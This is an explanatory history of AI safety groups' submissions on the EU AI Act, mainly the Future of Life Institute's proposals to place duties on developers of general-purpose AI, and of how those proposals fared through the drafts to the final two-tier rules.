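# The Future of Life Institute and AI Safety Groups' Input on the EU AI Act

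## The Commission's AI law and the first safety submissions, 2020 and 2021

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, and it became law in 2024. The Act bans a few uses of AI and sets strict requirements for others, such as those in hiring and education. It also places duties on companies that develop general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do many tasks and that other firms can build into their own products. The Commission's first draft had no rules for general-purpose AI. Ten months before that draft, groups that study the long-term dangers of AI had told the Commission that more general systems were coming, though some groups said this much more clearly than others.

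The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US-based non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, was one of these groups. In 2017 it organised the workshop that produced the Asilomar AI Principles, guidelines for AI development that more than 1,500 AI and robotics researchers have signed. The others were academic: the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, both at Cambridge, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

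### How the EU makes a law

An EU law normally starts with the European Commission. On a new subject, the Commission often first publishes a White Paper, which sets out policy options without any legal text, and invites the public to comment. Its AI White Paper presented options for a future legal framework. Officials then draft the law. When the Commission publishes that proposal, it opens another period for feedback and sends the text to the two bodies that can amend and adopt it: the European Parliament, which EU citizens elect, and the Council of the EU, where national ministers sit.

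Parliament and the Council each work out their own version. In the Council, officials from the member states go through the draft article by article. For example, the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a working paper from that November, shows Denmark's comments beside the Commission's first 29 articles. Negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission then meet in closed talks called trilogues and agree on a final text for Parliament and the Council to vote on.

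An outside group can try to influence any of these stages, but the early ones are by far the easiest to enter because anyone can comment on a White Paper or a proposal. The Commission has no duty to act on these comments, so a submission is good evidence of what a group wanted and when, but poor evidence that it had any effect.

### The White Paper and the replies of June 2020

The Commission published its White Paper on AI on 19 February 2020. The paper proposed new requirements only for "high-risk" applications. An application would generally be high-risk if it belonged to a sector where serious risks were likely, such as health care, transport or energy, and the particular use was also risky. Software that books hospital appointments would meet the first condition but not the second. A few uses, including recruitment and remote biometric identification, would count as high-risk in any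 sector. Before selling a high-risk application, a company would have to put it through a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the legal requirements. The consultation on the paper closed on 14 June 2020, as the journalist Samuel Stolton reported.

All three groups liked the plan. FLI and the Cambridge researchers urged the Commission not to weaken it, and FLI expected companies to push for a weaker one. The Oxford researchers wanted some clarifications and additions, and warned that careless regulation could stifle innovation. FLI's *Additional Comments on the “White Paper”* contains ten recommendations, the longest of which concerns AI systems that keep learning after they are sold. A check before sale reveals little about how such a system will behave a year later. FLI distinguished a voice assistant, where every device shares one central model that the maker can monitor, from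 an office cleaning robot that learns the habits of its own office and comes to behave differently from other robots of the same make. It wanted both kinds of system to undergo new conformity assessments at intervals that officials would set case by case. It admitted that nobody had worked out a good method for the robots, and suggested random audits as one possibility.

FLI also wanted makers of such systems to monitor them once they were on the market, much as drug companies have to monitor side effects. And it wanted to remove the product liability defence that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time of sale. FLI argued that anyone who sells a machine that keeps learning already knows it may learn something harmful, so the seller can foresee harm without knowing its exact form.

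Two other requests concerned the design of the whole law. FLI asked the Commission to count harm to society as well as harm to individuals. A media platform might reduce each user's wish to vote by an amount too small to measure, yet with enough users it could still seriously damage democratic decisions. FLI also asked for more than two tiers of risk, because a company that faces either heavy duties or none has every reason to argue for none. It pointed to the EU's classes for medical devices and to a five-level scheme from Germany's Data Ethics Commission, which ranged from no special measures to a ban. FLI's remaining requests covered the legal status of stand-alone software, voluntary labels for lower-risk products, and AI that gives people advice. FLI thought an AI financial adviser should have the same legal responsibilities to the customer as a human one.

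None of the ten recommendations is about general-purpose AI. FLI had worried about a different feature of future systems, which in hindsight was not the one that gave lawmakers the most trouble. ChatGPT, which made general-purpose AI a political subject at the end of 2022, ran on a model that OpenAI had finished training before release. Lawmakers struggled with how many things the model could do.

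The Future of Life Institute's *Foresight in AI Regulation Open Letter* (2020), published on the day the consultation closed, does mention generality. More than a hundred people signed it, most of them academics, with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell at the head of the list. They asked the Commission to legislate for AI "in the forms it is likely to take" as well as for the data-driven systems of the day. Future systems, they wrote, would be "more capable, more flexible, more general, more continually learning". The letter doesn't define generality or propose a rule for it. The prediction was right, but the Commission could have agreed with the whole letter without changing the law it was drafting.

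In the Centre for the Governance of AI's *Consultation on the European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the Oxford researchers asked how the White Paper's two tests would apply to applications that did not belong to any one sector, such as AI for cybersecurity, which many sectors use, and AI personal assistants, which have "general capabilities that extend across sectors". The tests gave no clear answer for either. The researchers warned that such systems "might evade regulatory scrutiny" even though they posed more risk than an application confined to one sector.

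A footnote to that passage cites OpenAI's language model GPT-3, announced only weeks earlier, and DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaZero and Agent57 as signs that AI was becoming more general. The submission acknowledged that such systems were not necessarily common yet. On this point, it asked the Commission only to clarify how it would assess applications that span several sectors, and did not suggest that developers of general systems should have duties of their own.

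*Response to the European Commission's consultation on AI*, submitted by Belfield, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues at Cambridge and dated 15 June 2020, made 28 recommendations, one of which was that "These requirements should also apply to suppliers of multi-purpose AI components." Their one-paragraph argument begins with the fact that companies selling AI applications increasingly build them from parts bought from other companies. The law could make the seller of the finished application solely responsible, and require only that the supplier's terms of sale not stop the seller from complying. The Cambridge researchers called this "clearly insufficient", because the bought-in part may be exactly what needs testing and inspection. They added that the problem would grow, because AI components were becoming more general and companies were combining them into larger systems.

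FLI and others made this argument at much greater length two years later, but among these groups' 2020 submissions, only the Cambridge one contains it. The recommendation comes near the end of a long document, directly after one about companies that pass off human labour as AI, and Belfield and colleagues did not work out which requirements a supplier could meet without knowing what its customers would build. They gave more space to other proposals, including a request that companies keep records of the computing power they use to build a system, a quantity on which the final Act later set a threshold.

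These three warnings came from one small community whose members read and signed each other's work. Haydn Belfield, José Hernández-Orallo and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped write the Cambridge submission, also signed FLI's letter. So did two people from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and three from The Future Society, another AI policy group. FLI and the Cambridge researchers both recommended the German risk tiers. Like FLI, the Oxford researchers wanted companies to disclose when an AI adviser serves its maker's interests over the user's, and they cited a paper that Anthony Aguirre of FLI had co-written.

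### The April 2021 proposal and its intended purposes

The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021 (EU Monitor, *Harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2021). It replaced the White Paper's two tests with classes of risk, based mostly on what people would use an AI system for. According to the European Parliament's briefing *Artificial intelligence act*, the Commission wanted to prohibit systems with "unacceptable" risks and allow a wide range of high-risk systems subject to requirements.

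The proposal banned social scoring by public authorities, two kinds of manipulation, and, with some exceptions, live remote biometric identification by police in public places. High-risk systems were mainly those with a use listed in Annex III, which covered eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. Some other systems, such as chatbots, had to meet only transparency rules, and most AI faced no new duties. The proposal thus included the additional tiers that FLI and the Cambridge researchers had wanted, but the German Data Ethics Commission had suggested them earlier and had more influence in Brussels than either.

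Most of the duties fell on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The provider of a high-risk system had to run a quality management system, write technical documentation, keep logs, carry out the conformity assessment, register the system and correct faults, according to the Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *EU proposes new artificial intelligence regulation* (2021), which appeared a few days before the official text. Certain breaches could cost a company up to €30 million or 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to Fieldfisher's *The EU unveils its AI regulation proposal*. A business or public body that only used a system professionally, called a "user" in the proposal and a "deployer" in the final Act, had lighter duties.

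A system's classification then depended on its intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. This works well enough for most software. A program that ranks job applicants, for example, has one purpose, which its maker has to state in order to sell it, and hiring is on the list of high-risk uses.

A developer that offers a large language model as a tool for producing text has no high-risk duties, because producing text is not on the list. If a small software firm buys access, adapts the model to rank job applicants, and sells the result, the firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It is then responsible for the quality of training data it has never seen and for the behaviour of a model it cannot inspect. The developer could examine both but has no obligations to the regulator. It also has a good reason to keep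 the model's stated purpose vague.

Under Article 28 of the proposal, an importer, distributor or user took on the provider's duties if it sold a high-risk system under its own name or changed the intended purpose of one already on the market. A change of purpose also released the original provider from those duties. That makes sense if a customer puts a finished product to a use its maker never had in mind, but a customer who gives a general-purpose model a purpose is doing what the developer sells it for. *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) attributes this misfit to the proposal's heavy reliance on intended purpose.

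The European Parliament's official summary lists a "single future-proof definition of AI" among the features of the proposal. The definition was broad, but a general-purpose model could meet it without falling into a risk class that carried significant obligations.

### The feedback of August 2021

The legal news site JD Supra reported that the feedback period closed on 6 August 2021 with 304 responses. The European Evangelical Alliance wanted AI that people might use for transhumanism to be labelled high-risk. In the European AI Forum's *Feedback to the European Commission’s regulation proposal on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a group of national AI associations complained that the definition of AI was too broad and would cover almost any software. The safety groups were asking the Commission to widen a law that parts of the industry wanted narrowed.

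FLI again made ten recommendations in Brakel's *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021), dated 4 August. It prepared them with AI researchers and think tanks such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, according to the Future of Life Institute's project page, *Strengthening the European Union AI Act*. General AI was now part of the main argument. According to a student's reading notes, the paper's fourth page says, "Future AI systems will be even more generalised than GPT-3." FLI concluded that the law should require a risk assessment covering all of a system's intended uses and foreseeable misuses, instead of sorting systems by a few purposes stated by the provider.

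To show what the existing approach would miss, FLI used an example from schools, which Eryk (2021) repeats in the *FLI Summer 2021 Newsletter*. The proposal would regulate an AI system that assesses students' performance, but if the same system also made biased recommendations of teaching materials, the rules would not cover them. FLI also had a real example of bias. According to a second set of student notes, the *Literature note on Future of Life, “FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act”*, GPT-3 tended to complete sentences about Muslims with shootings, bombs and murder. A bias like that is in the model itself, so it can appear in any product built on the model, whatever that product's stated purpose.

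The draft already contained part of what FLI wanted. Article 9 required providers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse when managing risks, but only for systems already classified as high-risk, and that classification depended largely on a system's stated purpose. FLI's change would have taken uses beyond the stated purpose into account during classification, the stage where this mattered for language models.

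Such an assessment would have no obvious end. The student who took the notes on Brakel's paper objected that a general system has endless possible misuses, and gave the example of the image generator DALL-E, which can imitate a living artist's style well enough to confuse buyers. The word "foreseeable" limits the task somewhat, but a developer with thousands of customers would still have to guess at thousands of uses, and it is hard to tell from the recommendation alone when the developer would have done enough. FLI's wording also did not settle which company had to do the assessment when one built the model and another built the product.

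The Commission proposed to ban AI that used subliminal techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause them physical or psychological harm. FLI thought this far too narrow and asked for a ban on any AI manipulation that damages fundamental rights or seriously distorts people's decisions. In the newsletter, Eryk says the ban should cover addictive advertising technology. FLI also asked for protection for whistleblowers at AI companies, a right to legal action for people affected by AI decisions, and larger "sandboxes", where firms can try out new services under supervision. According to the *Literature note*, it also wanted the proposed European Artificial Intelligence Board to be able to change the Act on its own. Taken literally, this was not possible, because the EU treaties do not let an advisory board rewrite a law.

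The Cambridge researchers Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021) put their *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation* on their own website on 10 August. On the Board, they asked only that it be able to propose changes to the annexes. They were also the ones who asked which company had to comply. They wrote of "increasingly general purpose AI systems, such as OpenAI's GPT-3 or DeepMind's MuZero" (MuZero had mastered several games without being told the rules). They expected other companies to take such systems off the shelf and tailor them, for example by training a general language model further to help with legal or medical decisions. They found it unclear whether the provider of the general system or the "downstream provider" would then have to meet the requirements, "a lack of clarity which could result in loopholes". They urged the Commission to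 address this before general-purpose systems became more dominant in the market.

This request is weaker than the one in the 2020 submission, even though five of the six authors had also signed that submission, which said that suppliers should have to follow the requirements. In 2021 Clarke and colleagues asked the Commission to work out how to spot risky uses of such systems and bring them under the rules, but left open who should have to comply. They may have thought a question would be more effective than a demand. They were more exact about Annex III, where the Commission could add new high-risk uses only within the eight existing areas. They wanted it to be free to add new areas too, and they identified the one line in Article 7 that it would have to delete. Their example was a personal digital assistant that gives people financial, legal or medical advice, which none of the eight areas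 appeared to cover.

By the end of the summer, FLI had asked the Commission to consider everything a general system might do, and Cambridge had asked who should assess it. The two issues have to be settled together. If the duty to assess every use falls on a small firm that rents access to another company's model, the firm will have to assess a system it cannot inspect. FLI addressed the question of who should be responsible in 2022, when it proposed a legal definition of general-purpose AI and accompanying draft articles (Future of Life Institute, 2022).

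## The case for putting duties on developers of general-purpose AI, 2022

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted both the company that develops a general-purpose system and the company that builds a product on it to be responsible. It first put this into legal language in March 2022, after lawmakers had begun to discuss their own articles on the subject. Its *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022) contained amendments on ten subjects, starting with general-purpose AI. In May, FLI published a separate paper on the subject, *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), which has the same definition and the same three draft articles, with a longer argument for them.

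### A definition and three draft articles

FLI defined a general-purpose AI system as one that can perform "generally applicable functions", such as image recognition, translation and answering questions, and that can have "multiple intended and unintended purposes". The first half repeats wording from a draft that Slovenia had circulated in the Council. To explain the second, FLI described an image recognition system that identifies signs of skin cancer and another that finds potholes in roads. Each has one intended purpose, but a single system that can do both has two. FLI's definition depended on this ability to do several tasks.

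Under this definition, a small company that trained an ordinary image classifier on photographs of moles and roads would have built a general-purpose AI system, and would have the same duties as OpenAI. Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser, pointed out in its November 2022 brief *Artificial Intelligence Act* that similar definitions would cover the object-detection models that Amazon, Google and Microsoft already rented out through their cloud services. Both FLI's version and the Council's included "pattern detection", which almost every AI system does. Muller (2023), in *General Purpose AI*, a brief for the Dutch responsible-AI organisation ALLAI, complained about its inclusion in the Council's version.

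In October 2022 five researchers, three of them affiliated with FLI, proposed a narrower definition. *A Proposal for a Definition of General Purpose Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Gutierrez, Aguirre and colleagues, 2022) defines a general-purpose system as one that can do many different tasks, including some for which nobody "intentionally and specifically trained" it. GPT-3 qualifies because it picked up skills that OpenAI had not set out to teach it. The classifier of moles and roads, FLI's own example from May, would no longer count. In a post for the OECD, *The European Union could rethink its definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, the researchers added that bundling several single-purpose programs into one product does not make it general in this sense. A weakness of their wording is that a developer could say it had intended to train its model for everything the model can do.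 Some critics of the industry preferred a broad definition. Myers West, Hanna and colleagues later warned against a law that covered only chatbots and language models, and recommended the Council's wording.

FLI's draft Article 4a required developers to meet the Act's requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) in full, and its other requirements for high-risk systems "to the fullest extent possible". Developers would also have to assess reasonably foreseeable misuse, give safety information to companies further down the supply chain, check regularly for new risks, and register their systems in an EU database.

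Article 15 was an odd choice for the one requirement without an escape clause. The Commission's text required a level of accuracy appropriate to the system's intended purpose, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose to measure accuracy against. The same model may summarise news reports well and court judgments badly. Muller thought developers could meet Article 15 only if lawmakers first rewrote it to refer to reasonably foreseeable uses.

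Draft Article 4b would require a conformity assessment for every general-purpose system before sale. As part of this, a notified body, an independent organisation approved by a government to check products, would examine the developer's quality management and technical documentation. This was more demanding than the Commission's proposal for most high-risk systems in Annex III, including hiring software, whose makers could do the check themselves. FLI argued that one thorough assessment of the underlying system would save work for the hundreds of companies building on it, but its draft articles contained no rule on how much of their own assessment those companies could skip.

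Draft Article 4c covered companies that put their own name on a general-purpose system or change its purpose. Each would become "one of the providers" alongside the original developer, whom the Commission's proposal would have released from responsibility at that point. FLI's explanatory note states clearly that both stay responsible, but the article is less clear. Its second sentence makes the developer "the provider unless the Article 28 conditions apply", which a developer's lawyer could read as keeping the release FLI wanted to end.

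Shrishak and Uuk (2022) made the argument in *The EU AI law will not be future-proof*, published on the news site Euractiv in May. Kris Shrishak worked at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and Risto Uuk at FLI. They opened with a large language model that Meta had just released to researchers. Meta admitted that the model was prone to toxic language and harmful stereotypes, yet the draft Act made its users responsible for its safety. Their remedy, in the passage that Open Future's *Future of Life Institute’s op-ed on GPAI* (2022) reproduces, was simpler than FLI's articles. They wanted the law to treat developers as providers, and companies that apply the systems as "exactly that: users". Read literally, this would give a firm that turns GPT-3 into a hiring tool only a user's lighter duties, whereas Article 4c would make it a provider as well.

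### The argument, premise by premise

FLI argued that developers of general-purpose AI must share the Act's duties because a flaw in a general-purpose system spreads to the products that companies build on it, and developers are best placed to find and fix the flaw. It also argued that the companies building these products, many of them small and European, cannot comply with the Act on their own.

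FLI supported the first premise by observing that a single language system can be the basis of several hundred applications. It again cited GPT-3's bias against Muslims, which small companies might discover only when they experimented with the system. Muller added that a job applicant rejected by one prejudiced recruiter can apply elsewhere, but if most employers screen applicants with the same model, the applicant will face the same error at most of them.

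This premise holds if it isn't overstated. In a revised edition of the May paper, the Future of Life Institute reasonably wrote that a single failure "could affect hundreds of downstream AI applications". The civil society groups that wrote to Parliament that October overstated the point when they said that any failure in the foundation "will be present in the downstream uses". A company can filter out some flaws or train them away, and a bias about religion hardly matters in a program that sorts photographs of machine parts.

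The second premise is only partly true, because finding a flaw and fixing it require different kinds of access. Researchers outside OpenAI discovered GPT-3's bias against Muslims by prompting the model and reading its output. A competent small firm could test its own product the same way, but it could not look through the original training data, change the underlying model, or add a logging function that the developer had left out.

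Mozilla described a case in which the developer also lacks access. Company A asks job applicants for writing samples and wants short summaries of them. It rents a language model from company B and fine-tunes it (trains it further) on samples and summaries from earlier applicants. This is a high-risk use. Company A cannot document B's training data or the model's architecture, and B may regard both as trade secrets. But B doesn't know how A uses the model and has never seen A's fine-tuning data, so it cannot test the summaries or plan how A's staff should supervise them. If the law made either company responsible for everything, that company could not comply.

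FLI credited ALLAI with the third premise, about small firms. ALLAI had argued in a policy paper that leaving general-purpose AI out of the Act would shift the whole burden of compliance to downstream companies, which might find it too heavy or even technically impossible to meet. Even with the developer's help, these companies would depend on it completely, and they would be liable for any damage without a proper way to seek redress from it. Fewer companies would then adopt such systems, and innovation would concentrate among the developers. The Cambridge researchers had already raised the problem of suppliers in 2020, but ALLAI turned it into an argument about competition. This suited FLI, which could now present duties on mostly American developers as help for European business.

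The small firms agreed. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance represents a network of 45,000 technology companies, many of which rent large models because they cannot afford to train them. Its *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators* said that members would have no access to the source data that Article 10 covers, and could not write the full technical documentation for Article 11 or guarantee that a developer had managed its risks properly. The Alliance asked that developers of "cutting-edge" systems carry "a fair share of the burden".

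The Alliance gave no figure for the cost, but its argument about data and documentation hardly depends on one, because a firm cannot describe data it has never seen, however much it spends. The firm could use its contract with the developer to request the information, though a start-up has little bargaining power. Muller worried that developers would use their contracts to limit their own liability, and expected Parliament to propose banning such terms.

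If neither company can comply alone, they have to divide the work. The *Call for better protections of people affected at the source* (2022), a letter to members of the European Parliament dated 25 October, proposed a principle for doing so: responsibility should follow each party's "level of control, resources and capabilities". FLI and The Future Society signed it with eight digital-rights and civil-liberties groups, among them Access Now, European Digital Rights and Shrishak's organisation. The signatories wanted developers to meet all the requirements for high-risk systems, where FLI's draft in May had mostly said "to the fullest extent possible". Companies using the systems would handle whatever depends on the particular use. Taken together, the proposals from Muller, Mozilla and the signatories suggest roughly this division:

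| Requirement | Developer's part | Downstream company's part |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Risks in the model that can reach customers' products | Risks of the particular use |
| Data (Article 10) | Original training data, with a statement of known gaps | Data for fine-tuning |
| Documentation (Article 11) | Design and architecture of the model | The adaptation and the finished product |
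| Record-keeping (Article 12) | Building in the ability to keep logs | Logging for the particular use |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Technical controls inside the system | Staff who supervise the system |
| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | Tests of the general system | Further tests under real conditions |

Muller concluded from her review that developers could meet virtually all the requirements, and that only they could meet some of them. She asked only which company was better able to comply, and expressly left aside whether anyone could comply at all. That was a serious question for large language models, because Article 10 called for training data that was relevant, representative, free of errors and complete, and no developer could show that about billions of web pages.

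### Industry's objections and the replies

On 27 September 2022, ten industry associations led by BSA (2022), the trade group for business software companies, asked the EU to keep general-purpose AI out of the Act. They said they supported the Act's aims, but their main argument was that the new proposals contradicted its design. The Commission had chosen to regulate uses because the same program can be harmless in one use and dangerous in another. By this reasoning, no one can assess the risk of a tool without an intended purpose. The associations wrote, in a paper that Tech Monitor quoted, that regulating such a tool anyway would mean regulating "a whole technology regardless of its risk classification".

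They gave the example of a tool that extracts information from documents such as university transcripts and government forms, and that customers adapt to their own needs. Under the proposals, its developer would have to assess the risks in advance for every sector in which a customer might work. The developer would also have to monitor the tool after sale, which could conflict with the EU's data protection law because the documents may contain personal data.

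Some academics share the associations' view of the Act's logic. An opinion piece from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc notes that the professional user, not the provider, determines whether a general-purpose system counts as low-risk or high-risk. *Truly risk-based regulation of artificial intelligence* (2024) calls the final Act's separate category for general-purpose models "inconsistent with a truly risk-based approach".

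Some risks exist before anyone has chosen a use for a model. FLI listed language models that had revealed personal data from their training or produced extremist content, and a developer can test for both without knowing who its customers are. Under the EU's later code of practice, developers of the most capable models must assess the risks of the model itself, including, as the law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains, risks that could spread along the value chain. Adam Leon Smith, who represented UK industry in the EU's AI standards group, told Tech Monitor that the danger is arguably greater when customers use a component in ways its developer never envisaged.

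For risks that do depend on use, Muller borrowed from product safety law the idea that a system should count as high-risk if its developer can reasonably foresee that customers will use it for something high-risk. To take the associations' own example, a developer that advertises a tool for reading university transcripts can foresee that a university will use it in admissions, and education is one of the high-risk areas. But the developer cannot know how accurate the tool has to be for a particular university, or who will check its mistakes. The associations were therefore right about requirements that depend on the setting, but these are only some of the Act's requirements.

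Opponents of these duties had a stronger argument when they said that most uses are low-risk. Muller conceded that under her approach general-purpose systems might always have to meet the high-risk requirements, even in harmless applications, but replied that compliance would improve their quality. That is a poor answer, because one could defend almost any rule for almost any product in the same way. Both sides were guessing about how the rules would affect access to AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) warned that they could deprive the EU of useful low-risk AI, while ALLAI predicted that Europeans would lose access to AI without them.

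FLI could have met much of this objection by limiting the duties to the largest or most capable systems, which were the ones its argument was about. It described the developers as "almost exclusively large multinational companies", and the October signatories wrote of a handful of very well-resourced ones. But FLI's articles had no threshold of size or capability, so they also applied to developers that were neither large nor well resourced.

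The associations said the proposals would severely damage open-source work in Europe, and Mozilla, which wanted duties on commercial developers, largely agreed. Volunteers and academics might stop publishing models if publication made them liable, which would leave the field to large companies and hide more research from public view. Mozilla proposed to exempt models released openly and outside any commercial service, if their makers also published the information others need to comply. The October signatories wanted the duties to apply however a developer made its system available. Yet one of their examples of a general-purpose system was BLOOM, an open language model that about a thousand researchers, mostly volunteers, had trained on a French public supercomputer.

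Leon Smith thought the burden on open-source developers was small because, under the latest draft, they could avoid the duties by adding a line or two to their instructions to rule out certain uses. Mozilla saw this as a defect because large companies could do the same. Both were right, since the clause kept the burden on volunteers small only by making the duties easy for everyone to avoid.

The associations also argued that duties should go to whoever can best reduce the risk. Matteo Quattrocchi, BSA's policy director, told Tech Monitor that the Act should assign obligations to "the entities best placed to mitigate challenges and concerns". This principle is very close to the one in the October letter, and it does not support leaving developers out, because they are the best-placed entity for training data and model design. It does support the associations' position on testing for a particular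 use and on human oversight.

The Tech Policy Press article *To regulate general purpose AI, make the model move* suggested that if downstream companies cannot comply because they lack access, the law could encourage developers to give them access, including a copy of the model. Customers could then examine the model directly, though a copy would not give a ten-person firm the skill to do so. Companies that sell access to a secret model would also have strong reasons to refuse.

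The weakest part of FLI's case was its reliance on developers' foresight. FLI wrote that developers are best placed to estimate how people will use and misuse their systems, though it acknowledged that they cannot foresee every use. In the same paper, FLI argued for regulation on the ground that these systems surprise even their developers. Its example was GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained to process ordinary language and which unexpectedly learned to write simple programs. Unforeseen abilities are a good reason for oversight, but they also make an assessment before sale less reliable.

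How much this matters depends on what the developer has to foresee. A developer can easily foresee that someone will use a language model to screen job applicants. It can check whether its model could be used for each purpose listed in Annex III. A capable language model could be used for nearly all of them, so Muller's test would make almost every such model high-risk, and the objection about low-risk uses would apply again. Predicting how the model will fail in one employer's hiring process is far harder, because the failure may come from instructions or fine-tuning data that the developer never sees.

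Article 4a of FLI's draft relied less on foresight. It would have required developers to keep checking for new risks after sale, including any found when someone investigated a new use. In March FLI had also asked for the proposed AI Board to monitor general-purpose systems, and mentioned that researchers had been surprised to find GPT-3 could do calculations. Checks after sale can catch risks a developer failed to predict, but only if the developer hears about what goes wrong in its customers' products, and FLI's articles did not require customers to report problems to the developer.

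## What became of the requests in the law, 2021 to 2026

The small firm in the earlier example adapts a large language model to rank job applicants and sells the result to employers. FLI's draft articles of 2022 would have made both the firm and the model's developer providers of the hiring tool. EU lawmakers tried several other ways of dividing the duties between such companies. The final Act gives some duties to nearly every developer of a general-purpose model, but the demanding ones apply only to developers of the most capable models.

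### The hiring tool in the drafts

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 placed all the duties of a high-risk provider on the firm and none on the developer. General-purpose AI first got its own article, Article 52a, that autumn, during Slovenia's Council presidency. It appeared in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), a compromise text dated 29 November. Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* read the article as excluding all general-purpose systems from the law.

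That reading is right for the hiring tool. Under the article's first paragraph, selling or using a general-purpose system does not by itself bring the system under the Act. Under the next two, anyone who sells or uses such a system for a regulated purpose, or builds it into a product with one, becomes the provider. The firm therefore has every duty and the developer has none, not even a duty to answer the firm's questions. However, a developer that sold its own model as a hiring tool would be a provider like any other.

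Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) reproduces the explanation that came with Slovenia's proposed article, which was that general-purpose systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose". A system without an intended purpose could hardly be high-risk. The Cambridge researchers had asked in August which company would have to comply, and under Slovenia's proposal only the downstream company would.

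France took over the presidency in January 2022 and deleted Article 52a in May. According to Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022), the new articles covered general-purpose systems "which may be used as high risk AI systems" and gave their developers some of the Act's duties. Under the French text (Council of the EU, 2022), developers should also cooperate with the companies that make the final product so that those companies can comply.

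The Council's agreed position of December 2022 went further by requiring the developer of a model that might end up in a hiring tool to meet the high-risk requirements, in a version that the Commission would later adapt to general-purpose AI. The developer would check its own compliance and give the firm the information the firm needed. But Article 4c exempted the developer from these duties if its instructions excluded every high-risk use, unless it had sufficient reason to expect misuse. If a developer successfully relied on this exemption, the firm would be in the same position as under Article 52a, and would also be in breach of the developer's instructions.

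Of all the official texts, Parliament's of June 2023 came closest to FLI's articles. It gave the developer duties regardless of what the developer's instructions said. Anyone who released a "foundation model", Parliament's term for a model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, would have to reduce foreseeable risks, control the quality of the training data, register the model and write documentation that allowed firms like this one to comply. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) explains that Parliament wanted developers to deal with problems such as biased language early, regardless of the final application. The firm would still be the provider of the hiring tool. As Muller had expected, Parliament also wanted to protect small firms from unfair contract terms that their suppliers imposed.

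### FLI's trilogue paper and the December compromise

Brakel and Uuk's *FLI Position Paper* (July 2023) set out what FLI wanted from the final negotiations. Much of it combined the stronger parts of Parliament's and the Council's texts. Brakel and Uuk wanted Parliament's duties for developers to apply to all general-purpose systems, as in the Council's version, and not only to foundation models. They defined a general-purpose system as one that people can use in, and adapt to, "a wide range of distinct and downstream tasks", including some it was not specifically designed for.

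They had a good reason to want a single category. If models that other companies build on carried more duties than models sold directly to the public, a developer could avoid the extra duties by temporarily barring European firms from building on its model. The two kinds of model would also have been hard to tell apart. Their own table lists Anthropic's Claude as sold only directly, although Anthropic was already supplying it to companies such as Notion and Quora.

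The paper also filled a gap in FLI's 2022 articles. Customers would now have to tell the developer about events that presented a risk, and stop using the system in the meantime. Developers would carry out "know your customer" checks, as banks do, asking what each customer intended to build and checking regularly that this was still true. If they found a risk, they would restrict or withdraw access. Brakel and Uuk expected the checks to apply to only a select number of customers, but their draft clause has no such limit. FLI had complained that small firms depended on large developers, and the clause would have given those developers a legal reason to inspect the firms and cut them off.

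FLI again asked for an assessment by a notified body before sale, whereas the Council had wanted developers to assess themselves. Brakel and Uuk also asked for outside tests for dangerous capabilities, such as usefulness for making weapons, and wanted auditors to be able to refuse certification. They supported Parliament's proposal for an AI Office and wanted it to be an independent EU agency. It would hear from civil society, receive developers' release plans and give vetted researchers access to models.

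Brakel and Uuk asked lawmakers to delete Article 4c, arguing that it would exempt developers even if they were "fully aware" of a significant risk. They exaggerated somewhat, since the Council's text denied the exemption to a developer with sufficient reason to expect misuse. But a regulator would have had to show what the developer had reason to expect, and the firm would have had no help in the meantime.

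The negotiators left foundation models until late in the talks. A Council of the EU note before the fourth trilogue listed them, along with governance, among the topics still to settle, and offered possible compromises but no draft wording. In November, France, Germany and Italy proposed in a joint paper that developers of foundation models follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. Agence Europe's *AI Act, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise* reported that the three governments still did not support Spain's approach as ambassadors prepared to discuss it on 1 December, five days before what might be the last trilogue.

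The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December, after what Gstrein and colleagues call a 36-hour marathon. The deal kept binding rules for all general-purpose models, against the wishes of the three governments, but the rules were lighter than Parliament's. A Council of the EU note for the fifth trilogue had accepted that such rules would need central enforcement through an AI Office. The deal also exempted openly released models from some of the duties, as the European Commission's *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023) had already proposed. Gstrein and colleagues mention rumours that the exemption was partly meant to favour European companies such as France's Mistral AI.

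### Two tiers in the final Act

The Act puts general-purpose models into two tiers. Under Article 53, every developer must write technical documentation for the authorities, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of openly released models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model is in the upper tier.

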